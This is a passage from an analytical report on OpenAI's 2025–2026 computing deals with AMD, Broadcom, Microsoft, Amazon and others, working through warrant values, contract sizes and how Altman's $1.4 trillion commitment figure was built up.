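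### AMD's 6 gigawatts

OpenAI (2025) described a multi-year agreement covering several generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs. The first gigawatt, of MI450 chips, was due to start operating in the second half of 2026. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, describes only that first gigawatt as "a binding commitment". OpenAI can buy it directly or through other companies. The filing mentions no obligation to buy the other five gigawatts.

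Even one gigawatt was a very large order for AMD. The chips for a gigawatt cost roughly $35 billion, according to *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025). RTÉ reported that analysts expected AMD's revenue for all of 2025 to be about $33 billion.

To win the order, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI could buy up to 160 million new AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. AMD had 1.62 billion shares at the time, so the new shares would equal just under 10 percent of the existing ones, or 9 percent of the company once they were issued.

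OpenAI earns the shares in stages. It can claim the first batch after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and it gets all 160 million only if it or its partners buy the full 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600. OpenAI loses any shares it hasn't earned by October 5, 2030, so it has a reason to order early. AMD blacked out the detailed schedule in the public version of the warrant, so outsiders can't tell how many shares come with each gigawatt.

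Purchases by approved partners also count, so a cloud company could buy AMD's chips and rent them to OpenAI, and OpenAI would still earn the shares. In a possible example from November 2026, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity for six years. TensorWave was running only 35 megawatts at the time. It put the new capacity at about 8 percent of the 6 gigawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026), but the companies did not confirm that it counts toward the total.

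### How far the warrant could cut the price

Investors valued AMD at $267 billion just before the deal, or about $165 a share. At $35 billion per gigawatt, chips for all 6 gigawatts would cost $210 billion. The table compares that cost with the value of 160 million shares at different prices.

| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Portion of the $210 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $165 (before the deal) | $26 billion | 13 percent |
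| $454 (late November 2026) | $73 billion | 35 percent |
| $600 (the final target) | $96 billion | 46 percent |

At $600 a share, the warrant would reduce the chips' cost from $35 billion to $19 billion per gigawatt. The $165 row is a baseline, because OpenAI can't earn all the shares unless AMD's price reaches $600. AMD has not published its chip prices. If it charges less than $35 billion per gigawatt, as a challenger to Nvidia might, the warrant would cover a larger share of the cost.

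AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) calls the warrant "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign, and both companies agreed to report it as a sales discount for tax purposes. AMD's shareholders bear the cost because each ends up owning a smaller part of the company. Nvidia, by contrast, would have received OpenAI shares for its money.

The warrant has two drawbacks as a way to pay for data centers. OpenAI receives shares only after chips arrive, so someone has to pay AMD for the first gigawatt before the warrant yields anything. OpenAI could then sell shares to help pay for the next batch. The discount also depends on AMD's share price. If investors lost faith in AI, the price would probably fall and OpenAI could miss the warrant's price targets, just as raising money elsewhere became harder.

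AMD's share price has so far moved in OpenAI's favor, passing $600 by early October 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. It then fell, and Scott (2026) calculated in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that the full warrant was worth about $72.6 billion by late November. OpenAI still had to take the chips, and AMD had only just begun shipping the MI450 when it recorded a $1.1 billion charge for its deals with OpenAI and Meta, as International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) reported on November 4.

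In February 2026, AMD offered Meta a nearly identical deal, with a warrant for 160 million shares that was also tied to 6 gigawatts of purchases and a final share price target of $600. Meta had far more money than OpenAI, so a shortage of cash doesn't fully explain the OpenAI warrant. AMD was willing to give a lot of stock to any customer large enough to establish it as a serious alternative to Nvidia.

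### Broadcom and OpenAI's own chip

The Broadcom agreement was larger than the AMD one but much less firm. OpenAI and Broadcom had signed only a term sheet, which, like a letter of intent, sets out the main points of a deal before the full contract. OpenAI would design the chips and systems, and Broadcom would help develop them and supply the networking (OpenAI, 2025). The companies planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.

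Neither company gave a price, and OpenAI said the deal involved no investment or shares. Bass and Ghaffary put the cost of chips for 10 gigawatts at more than $350 billion at current prices. They also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI planned to spend "tens of billions of dollars" on Broadcom's chips. These figures can't both describe the full 10 gigawatts, because even at half of current prices the chips would cost more than $175 billion.

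The "tens of billions" may have referred to a first order, with the rest of the 10 gigawatts left for later. In June 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company had a contractual commitment for 1.3 of the 10 gigawatts, to be installed in 2027, according to a transcript on VectorShift. At $35 billion per gigawatt, those chips would cost about $46 billion.

In December 2025, Tan had called the announcement "an agreement to be aligned" on developing 10 gigawatts and said he expected little of it in 2026, according to another VectorShift transcript. He said the separate work on the chip itself was at a very advanced stage and would include a firm commitment.

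The chip arrived roughly on time. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom was shipping OpenAI's first design, Jalapeno, by September 2026. Tan, whose company was selling the chip, said it could run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. Financing the larger plan was still an issue, and Broadcom had brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

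### Whose $10 billion order

In September 2025, Tan told analysts that an unnamed customer had ordered $10 billion of AI hardware. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* identified the customer as OpenAI, citing the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal. In October, Bass and Ghaffary also named OpenAI as the customer, citing people familiar with the matter, and wrote that the new agreement confirmed what Tan had hinted at.

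On the December call, Tan said that Anthropic had placed the order. It was for racks of Ironwood, a chip that Google designs and Broadcom helps to make. Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion of hardware.

Tan also mentioned a new customer that had placed a $1 billion order for late 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reported that he declined to answer when an analyst asked whether this was OpenAI. If it was, OpenAI's first firm order was a tenth of the size the press had reported. Either way, the $10 billion shouldn't be counted among OpenAI's commitments, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI had placed a binding order with Broadcom by September.

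### Memory from South Korea

OpenAI had also been looking for memory chips, which AI processors need in large quantities. On October 1, Altman met South Korea's president and the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix's parent group in Seoul. Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply Stargate, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies planned to increase production of DRAM, the working memory that feeds data to processors, toward 900,000 wafers a month. Manufacturers cut many chips from each wafer, which is a disc of silicon.

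Tom's Hardware estimated that this was around 40 percent of world DRAM output, based on capacity of about 2.07 million wafers a month in 2025. The estimate compares a future target with current production, so OpenAI's share would be lower if the industry expanded. The companies gave no price and no date for reaching the target.

The letters don't clearly add to the total of OpenAI's commitments. Makers of AI processors usually package memory with their chips, so the prices of Nvidia's and AMD's systems already include much of it, and counting it separately would count that part twice. But the letters show that OpenAI took its larger plans seriously enough to look for shortages further down the supply chain.

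### Sora 2 and the share sale

On September 30, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates short videos with sound, and a social app for sharing them. Generating video takes far more computing than generating text, so a popular video app would strain OpenAI's capacity much as the image generator had in March.

Sora 2 came too late to have started either chip deal. OpenAI and AMD signed a supply agreement, a warrant and a share registration agreement five days after Sora 2 launched, and lawyers would have needed longer than that to draft them. Altman said that OpenAI had been working with Broadcom for 18 months, which means that project began in about April 2024. OpenAI's staff had tested Sora 2 before its release and may have included video in their forecasts. But when OpenAI announced the Broadcom agreement, it cited its 800 million weekly users and didn't mention video.

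In early October, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. SoftBank's round in March had valued it at $300 billion. The sellers received the money, so the sale gave OpenAI nothing to spend on chips.

The higher valuation could still have helped. To raise $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, OpenAI had to give investors about 13 percent of the company, but at $500 billion it would have to give them only 8 percent. Investors' willingness to buy at that price could also have somewhat reassured a supplier deciding whether to make chips for OpenAI. The sale is therefore a plausible reason for confidence on both sides, but its timing is weak evidence of why OpenAI chose these suppliers or amounts.

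### Suppliers other than Nvidia

OpenAI's wish to depend less on Nvidia explains its choice of suppliers much better. Nvidia's systems are the largest cost of a new site, so a cheaper chip is the most obvious way for OpenAI to save money. Google had already developed its own AI chips with Broadcom and had lower costs than companies such as Meta, according to Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. OpenAI intended its own chip mainly for running finished models, which takes more computing as the number of users grows.

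OpenAI also chose Broadcom's Ethernet networking over Nvidia's technology, which Bass and Ghaffary interpreted as a hedge. "If you do your own chips, you control your destiny," Tan said on an OpenAI podcast.

The AMD deal may have improved OpenAI's position in its talks with Nvidia. OpenAI and Nvidia's September letter still lacked final terms, and OpenAI could now point to another supplier that was offering a tenth of its shares. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI used the deal this way.

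A need for money would explain OpenAI's agreement with AMD better than its agreement with Broadcom. AMD, like Nvidia, offered something that would help OpenAI pay for its chips. Broadcom did not, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell Bass and Ghaffary how OpenAI would finance the Broadcom chips. If OpenAI had been choosing suppliers mainly for their money, it would have had little reason to announce a 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom.

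### One plan and several suppliers

OpenAI announced its plans with Nvidia (10 gigawatts), AMD (6 gigawatts) and Broadcom (10 gigawatts) within 22 days. Its executives had probably decided by the summer to seek far more compute, and then negotiated with several suppliers at once. Nothing OpenAI learned about its models or customers in those 22 days could have justified three separate commitments of that size, and Altman was already talking about trillions of dollars in August. If so, the dates of the announcements depended mostly on when each negotiation finished.

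Altman relied on a few executives, including Brockman and Friar, for the negotiations and used almost no outside advisers, according to a Financial Times report summarized by UNN. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Goldman (2025) that Brockman insisted on thinking big, which suggests that some of the pressure for a large deal came from OpenAI.

The three announcements therefore shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence about what drives OpenAI's spending. If new evidence about AI persuaded its executives to expand, it did so once, before any of these deals. Rising demand could also have influenced that decision, but neither factor explains why OpenAI announced 6 gigawatts one week and 10 the next.

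The amounts suggest that OpenAI was leaving itself room to choose among suppliers. It had 26 gigawatts of planned chips but had identified sites for only about 7 gigawatts, and Broadcom would supply racks without the buildings to house them. OpenAI would have to find many more sites or use the three suppliers partly as alternatives to one another. Because it had promised to buy only AMD's first gigawatt, it could wait to see whose chips were cheapest and arrived on time. Brockman, however, seemed to want all 26 gigawatts, and called Broadcom's 10 "a drop in the bucket" compared with what OpenAI needed.

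### The $1 trillion tally

In the week of the AMD announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had signed about $1 trillion of computing deals in 2025. The deals would give OpenAI more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity over the next decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark*. Crypto News Navigator broke the total down into up to $500 billion for Nvidia, $300 billion for AMD, $300 billion for Oracle and over $22 billion for CoreWeave.

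Those figures add up to $1.12 trillion, but the total mixes construction costs with rent. The Nvidia and AMD amounts match their gigawatts multiplied by OpenAI's usual $50 billion per gigawatt, which is the cost of a whole site. The Oracle and CoreWeave amounts are rent. Pricing Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts at the same rate and leaving out CoreWeave would lower the total slightly, to $1.03 trillion.

Only about a third of the tally was under contract, roughly $357 billion for Oracle, CoreWeave and the chips for AMD's first gigawatt. The tally also came before the Broadcom agreement, which would add $500 billion for another 10 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt. That may be how the Financial Times later arrived at the $1.5 trillion that UNN cites.

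Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that OpenAI could meet any of these commitments, noting that it could lose about $10 billion that year. The figures support his doubt about the plans as a whole. If OpenAI rented 20 gigawatts at about $11 billion per gigawatt a year, it would owe about $220 billion a year, well above the $125 billion of revenue it was aiming for in 2029. The incentives from Nvidia and AMD would not close the gap, because they totaled at most $196 billion, less than one year's rent.

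His objection is weaker as a prediction that OpenAI would default, because the company could decline to order most of the chips. Altman said that profitability was "not in my top-10 concerns," The Decoder reported.

Luria also suggested that OpenAI was following Silicon Valley's "fake it until you make it" habit, and that many big companies now had "a lot of skin in the game". Suppliers that have spent heavily on a customer have a reason to keep it in business, so the deals could make them more likely to help OpenAI again. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) quotes a senior OpenAI executive who came close to confirming this approach, describing the strategy as finding ways to "leverage other people's balance sheets". By late November 2025, the investment firm Blue Owl and data-center companies such as Crusoe were relying on OpenAI deals to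 service about $28 billion of loans, and banks were discussing lending another $38 billion to Oracle and the developer Vantage to build more sites for OpenAI.

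## October and November 2025: the Microsoft and Amazon cloud contracts

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Six days later, it announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Both were signed contracts, unlike most of the chip plans OpenAI had announced earlier in October. The timing of both depended on a change in OpenAI's legal structure, which the company completed on October 28.

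### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Such a company can earn unlimited profits for its shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and holds shares worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote that the company made several changes as a result of nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

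Microsoft (2025) valued its roughly 27 percent stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. That implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, the same as in the employee share sale earlier in October. Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent if OpenAI's recent funding rounds had not brought in new investors.

The restructuring made it easier for OpenAI to raise money because it replaced investors' rights to future profits with shares, which are easier to value and sell. OpenAI would also need shares for a stock-market listing, and RTÉ noted that Reuters had reported the company was already preparing for one. Fortune (2025) wrote that the agreement lifted long-standing restrictions on OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

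OpenAI also had to meet a SoftBank deadline around the end of the year to keep $20 billion of its funding round, and it badly needed the money. On an October 29 earnings call, Microsoft (2025) told analysts that a $4.1 billion charge for July to September was entirely its share of OpenAI's losses. Microsoft's stake was between 27 and 32.5 percent, which implies that OpenAI lost roughly $13 billion to $15 billion in those three months. OpenAI's operating loss for all of 2024 was $8.78 billion, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the quarterly loss may include non-cash accounting items.

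### What Microsoft gave up and what it got

Microsoft had a large claim on the old company's profits, so OpenAI needed Microsoft to agree to exchange that claim for shares. This gave Microsoft a strong position in the negotiations, especially as SoftBank's deadline approached.

Microsoft supported the restructuring and gave up the right of first refusal it had held since January on OpenAI's new computing capacity. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies and run most of its own, including ChatGPT, on any cloud. The main exception was the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. It stayed exclusive to Azure.

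In return, Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models OpenAI builds after reaching AGI. Microsoft also kept its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights to the API until AGI. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts must confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI before those two rights end.

The last major term was OpenAI's commitment to buy an "incremental" $250 billion of Azure services, on top of its existing commitments. Microsoft did not say when the purchases would start, how long they would run, how many gigawatts they would cover or where the capacity would be. OpenAI is due to pay Oracle about $13 billion per gigawatt each year. At that rate, $250 billion would rent nearly 4 gigawatts for five years, or a little under 3 for seven. OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

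### A need for compute or the price of consent

OpenAI seems to have agreed to the $250 billion Azure purchase partly to win concessions from Microsoft. Microsoft announced the purchase and the end of its right of first refusal in the same sentence, and GeekWire says OpenAI agreed to the purchase "in exchange" for looser restrictions. OpenAI's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, says one team advised on "the partnership and Azure compute transactions", so the companies probably negotiated the two together.

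Microsoft had the right of first refusal on all of OpenAI's new business, but it didn't want all of it. By late 2024, OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) similarly said that the $1.4 trillion of commitments Altman cited the same day far exceeded what Microsoft would want on its balance sheet. Microsoft therefore exchanged an option that it would often decline for a guaranteed sale, and OpenAI no longer had to offer each new project to Microsoft before signing with someone else.

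The lack of any delivery schedule also suggests that OpenAI wasn't buying because it was short of compute, since a company in that position would normally care a great deal about when the compute arrives. When OpenAI rented capacity from Oracle, it gave a figure in gigawatts, and the partners later named the sites. Microsoft was also poorly placed to supply compute quickly. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said on the October call that demand for Azure was well ahead of supply and that she expected the shortage to last until at least the end of June 2026.

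But OpenAI did need Azure. Hood said that OpenAI's Azure commitments had helped more than double Microsoft's new commercial bookings in the July to September quarter, and that those bookings did not include the $250 billion. OpenAI had therefore been buying more from Microsoft before the restructuring was final. The shortage also gave OpenAI a reason to order far ahead, because a customer with a signed contract has a better claim on capacity that opens in 2027 or 2028.

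In January 2026, Hood said the contract reflected OpenAI's "multi-year demand needs" (Microsoft). She had an interest in presenting it that way to investors, but later sales support her. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. At that rate, OpenAI would spend the contract's $250 billion in a little over six years. It would take longer if some of the $10 billion was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than payment for cloud services, as it may have been, but the contract was still not far larger than OpenAI could use.

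The size of the contract is harder to interpret. At the end of December 2025, Microsoft had a backlog of $625 billion in signed commercial contracts, and about 45 percent of it, or $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Subtracting the new $250 billion leaves roughly $31 billion from earlier contracts, though that amount could be somewhat larger because Microsoft reports its backlog after subtracting reserves. On these figures, OpenAI's new commitment was about eight times what it still had to buy under its earlier Azure contracts. An increase that large looks like part of a bargain for Microsoft's consent, but OpenAI had promised Oracle even more that summer without needing Oracle's consent to anything.

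Most likely, OpenAI would have bought a lot of Azure capacity anyway, probably in smaller orders as it had that summer, but the restructuring led it to promise a very large amount at once. The restructuring explains the date better than any shortage does. The companies have not published enough to show how much of the $250 billion OpenAI would have ordered without the restructuring.

OpenAI gave up much less than $250 billion for Microsoft's consent, because it gets computing power for that money. It did lose the freedom to spend the money elsewhere if another supplier turned out to be cheaper or faster. It also took on an obligation about 20 times the $12.7 billion of revenue it was aiming for in 2025.

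On the October call, JP Morgan analyst Mark Murphy asked how Microsoft judged whether young AI companies could honor contracts on that scale. Nadella answered that Microsoft builds data centers that any customer, or Microsoft's own products, can use. Hood added that Microsoft doesn't need the chips until a contract starts, and that some large contracts have "delivery dates over time", so it can check on a customer before spending most of the money. Microsoft could therefore accept OpenAI's commitment without being certain that OpenAI would honor it.

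On the same call, Nadella was asked about AGI and said he did not expect anyone to achieve it, as defined in the contract, "anytime soon". He had a commercial reason to reassure investors, since AGI would end some of Microsoft's rights. But the answer also fits Microsoft's business of selling computing power, which profits from rising use of AI whether or not AGI arrives.

In April 2026, the companies revised their agreement again, allowing OpenAI to sell all its products, including the API, on any cloud and making Microsoft's license non-exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). They didn't mention the $250 billion, but most of it was apparently still in place in July, when Microsoft (2026) reported that its backlog had grown 84 percent in a year, or 25 percent excluding OpenAI.

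### Amazon's $38 billion

The Amazon contract was much smaller and much more specific than the Azure one. OpenAI (2025) said it would pay $38 billion over seven years for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs in the data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI would start using them immediately. Amazon aimed to have all the capacity running before the end of 2026, and OpenAI could expand the arrangement after that.

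The price averages about $5.4 billion a year. The GPUs were GB200s and GB300s, which were on sale in 2025, so Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt is a reasonable guide to their cost. Allowing for Amazon's profit, OpenAI was probably renting about half a gigawatt, roughly a quarter as much compute as it already had.

Customer demand explains the Amazon contract better than it explains most of OpenAI's other deals from fall 2025. The GPUs already existed, the capacity would arrive within 14 months, and OpenAI named running ChatGPT as one of its uses. Oracle, by comparison, would receive no payments under its contract until 2027. The Amazon contract wasn't only for serving existing users, though, because OpenAI also planned to train new models on Amazon's chips.

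OpenAI probably signed with Amazon in November because Microsoft's right of first refusal had ended the week before, since OpenAI had already been short of chips for more than a year. GeekWire found that OpenAI and Amazon had signed a nondisclosure agreement as early as May 2023, and gave Microsoft's rights as a likely reason they hadn't made a deal sooner. The companies could hardly have negotiated a seven-year contract in six days, so they had probably settled most of it while OpenAI was still finishing its agreement with Microsoft.

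Microsoft's right of first refusal had not stopped OpenAI from signing with CoreWeave, Oracle and Google. Microsoft may have been less willing to let a large order go to Amazon, Azure's biggest competitor, or OpenAI may have preferred not to ask while it needed Microsoft's support for the restructuring. Neither company has said which.

OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure after October, so OpenAI could run ChatGPT on Amazon's computers but could not sell API access to its main models through Amazon. Amazon's customers could already use OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

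In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years, including about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions (Amazon).

### Anthropic's agreement with Google

On October 23, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models, would get access to up to one million TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The companies valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to provide well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. OpenAI announced the Azure purchase on October 28 and the Amazon contract on November 3.

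Anthropic's agreement with Google can't have caused the Azure purchase. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* (2025) didn't report the talks until October 22. By then, OpenAI had spent most of a year on its restructuring and had a preliminary, non-binding agreement with Microsoft. Taylor had mentioned that agreement in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, where he said the restructuring would help OpenAI raise the capital it required. OpenAI's executives may have heard about Anthropic's plans privately, but a rival's deal isn't needed to explain a transaction they were already completing.

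Anthropic's deal with Google is also an unlikely trigger for the Amazon contract. The contract came eleven days later, which is a short time to arrange $38 billion of purchases. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have been trying to outdo Anthropic, since it was renting perhaps half as much capacity from Amazon as Anthropic expected to get from Google in 2026. None of the companies connected the two deals in their announcements.

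Similar pressures can explain both. Anthropic said it needed the chips to serve more than 300,000 business customers, and that its number of large accounts had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. By September it had ordered from Broadcom $10 billion of equipment based on Google's chips, so its expansion had begun well before the October announcement. Two companies with fast-growing sales and too little compute will often sign large contracts within days of each other without either responding to the other.

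Anthropic's large order with Google may have made Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, keener to win OpenAI as a customer. But Anthropic said that Amazon remained its primary cloud provider and training partner, and that the two companies were still building a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips, so Amazon was not at imminent risk of losing Anthropic's business.

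## The $1.4 trillion total: what it counted and how it was restated

On October 28, the day OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft, Altman gave a single figure for all of OpenAI's plans. He said on a livestream that the company was committed to developing 30 gigawatts of computing for $1.4 trillion, according to techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*. He used the same dollar figure on November 6 but described it differently. He did not list the deals behind it either time, and by February 2026 OpenAI was giving investors a figure less than half as large.

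### Two descriptions of one figure

Altman repeated the October figure in a post on X the day after the livestream, putting OpenAI's commitments at about 30 gigawatts, with a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week* reported. He wrote that OpenAI was comfortable with that amount because of the growth it expected in model capability and revenue.

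On November 6, Altman wrote of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years," according to Dataconomy (2025). Unlike in October, he gave a time period, but he didn't give the capacity in gigawatts or say what kind of cost he meant.

The two descriptions are slightly inconsistent. Broadcom was due to finish installing OpenAI's racks at the end of 2029. If that equipment lasts five years, its full cost of ownership runs to the end of 2034, a year after Altman's eight-year period ends. He was probably speaking loosely, but the discrepancy means the total has no firm end date.

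It is also unclear whether $1.4 trillion is what OpenAI would pay in rent. Spread over 30 gigawatts, the total is $47 billion per gigawatt. Oracle's contract costs OpenAI about $67 billion per gigawatt over five years, and at that rate 30 gigawatts would cost $2 trillion. The capital cost of a gigawatt was a little over $40 billion at the time, so Altman's total looks more like the cost of building 30 gigawatts than of renting them. But he expected capital costs to halve eventually, and if he assumed that later sites would be much cheaper, the total could still be for rent.

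OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with Amazon between the two statements, and the total stayed the same. The unchanged total doesn't show whether Altman was counting Amazon, because adding $38 billion may not change a figure rounded to the nearest $100 billion.

### The backstop remark

Altman wrote the November post to calm an argument that his finance chief, Sarah Friar, had started the day before. At a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, Friar said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance chips. She spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen," meaning a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly," according to a transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm*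 (2025). She added that there was nothing in the works to announce.

Friar gave two financial reasons for wanting a guarantee. It would lower the cost of borrowing, and it would let a project borrow a larger share of its cost. The second effect matters more, as an invented but realistic example shows. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $35 billion of chips from 10 percent to 6 percent, the yearly payment over five years would fall from $9.2 billion to $8.3 billion. If it also persuaded lenders to cover 90 percent of a $50 billion site instead of 70 percent, the owners would put in $5 billion instead of $15 billion. Over 30 gigawatts, they would need $300 billion less. Taxpayers would take on the risk, and their main security would be chips that lose value quickly.

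Friar withdrew the remark that evening. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, adding that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Altman wrote the next day, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. He made an exception for chip factories in the United States, writing that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for those but had not formally applied. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also ruled out a federal rescue.

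Critics soon found a letter OpenAI had sent to the White House on October 27. In it, the company asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity, and for tax credits for AI servers and data centers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025). Altman answered that these proposals were meant for the whole industry and were unrelated to guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers.

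His denial was accurate in a narrow sense. A tax credit for data centers would still lower costs for Oracle and OpenAI's other landlords, and probably OpenAI's rent as well. OpenAI had also asked the White House in March for tax credits and loans for companies "building AI infrastructure," according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Altman in January 2026 to ask how OpenAI planned to meet its $1.4 trillion of commitments and when it would seek a bailout.

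The argument helps explain why Altman restated the total as he did. He wanted to show that OpenAI could pay for its commitments itself, so he set the $1.4 trillion beside annualized revenue of more than $20 billion, which he expected to grow to hundreds of billions by 2030. Spread over eight years, the commitments come to $175 billion a year. That is almost nine times the $20 billion in revenue, but it is easier to defend than the full total, which is 70 times revenue.

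Friar's remark also shows that the deals that fall had not solved OpenAI's financing problem. Nvidia had offered up to $100 billion, AMD had offered shares, and the restructuring had made it easier to sell stock. But a week after the restructuring, Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, was still looking for someone to guarantee the loans.

### Rebuilding the 30 gigawatts

Four agreements add up to almost exactly the capacity Altman gave.

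| Supplier | Gigawatts | What it would supply | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 | Chips and systems | Letter of intent |
| Broadcom | 10 | Chips and racks | Term sheet |
| AMD | 6 | Chips | Contract for 1, target for 5 |
| Oracle | 4.5 | Finished data centers, including chips | Contract |
| Total | 30.5 | | |

All four were public by October 13, two weeks before the livestream. The sum could also use the nearly 7 gigawatts of Stargate sites that OpenAI and its partners announced in September, in place of Oracle's 4.5. That gives 33 gigawatts, which Altman would more naturally have called "over 30."

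Both totals add chip capacity to data center capacity, so they may count some gigawatts twice. Each gigawatt of AMD chips needs a gigawatt of data center to run in, and Goldman reports that AMD's chips are to go into the Stargate sites. If all 6 gigawatts go there, the total of 33 falls to 27. The total of 30.5 also counts capacity twice if Oracle fills any of its sites with chips from the other three agreements. If those chips fill all of Oracle's sites, the total falls to 26 gigawatts, the combined capacity of the chips in the three agreements.

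The overlap with Nvidia is probably small, because Nvidia treated the chips in its letter as separate from those at Oracle and Microsoft. AMD's agreement is more open to double counting, because purchases by approved partners count toward its 6 gigawatts. For example, *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a contract between OpenAI and the cloud company TensorWave. If the AMD chips in that contract count toward the 6 gigawatts, a tally that includes both deals counts them twice.

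The Microsoft and Amazon deals are hard to fit into Altman's figure. The $250 billion Azure purchase would rent nearly 4 gigawatts for five years at Oracle's price, and the Amazon contract covers perhaps half a gigawatt. Adding both to the table gives about 35 gigawatts, well above Altman's figure. But adding them to the 26 gigawatts of chips and leaving out Oracle gives about 30.5, the same total as the table from a quite different list of deals.

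The list that includes Oracle is more likely to be right. Leaving Oracle out requires assuming that its data centers would use only chips from the other three agreements, which conflicts with what Nvidia said. Microsoft also gave no capacity figure for the Azure purchase, so Altman had no obvious number of gigawatts to add. If the list with Oracle is right, the Azure and Amazon contracts came on top of the $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI's stated commitments were nearer $1.7 trillion.

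Adding up dollars instead of gigawatts doesn't show what Altman's total counted. The amounts usually attached to each supplier were $350 billion for Broadcom, $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $100 billion for Nvidia, $90 billion for AMD, $38 billion for Amazon and $22 billion for CoreWeave. They come to $1.15 trillion, $250 billion less than Altman's total, even with Microsoft and Amazon included.

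Most of the shortfall comes from the Nvidia and AMD figures. The $100 billion is the amount Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI, not the price of 10 gigawatts of systems. The AMD figure implies $15 billion per gigawatt, compared with $35 billion for Broadcom. At $35 billion for each of the 26 gigawatts, the chips alone would cost $910 billion and the tally would rise to $1.52 trillion. That may be too high, since the rent OpenAI pays Oracle and Microsoft already covers the chips in their data centers. Citi analysts estimated that OpenAI would have to spend more than $1 trillion on the three chip deals within five years, according to an article Nenni reposted in *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*.

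Altman's figure falls within the range of these estimates. But outsiders can get from 26 to 35 gigawatts, and from $1.15 trillion to about $1.7 trillion, depending on what they reasonably choose to count.

### Three times the gigawatts at almost the same price

The price of a gigawatt hardly changed between January and October.

| Plan | Gigawatts | Cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate pledge, January | 10 | $500 billion | $50 billion |
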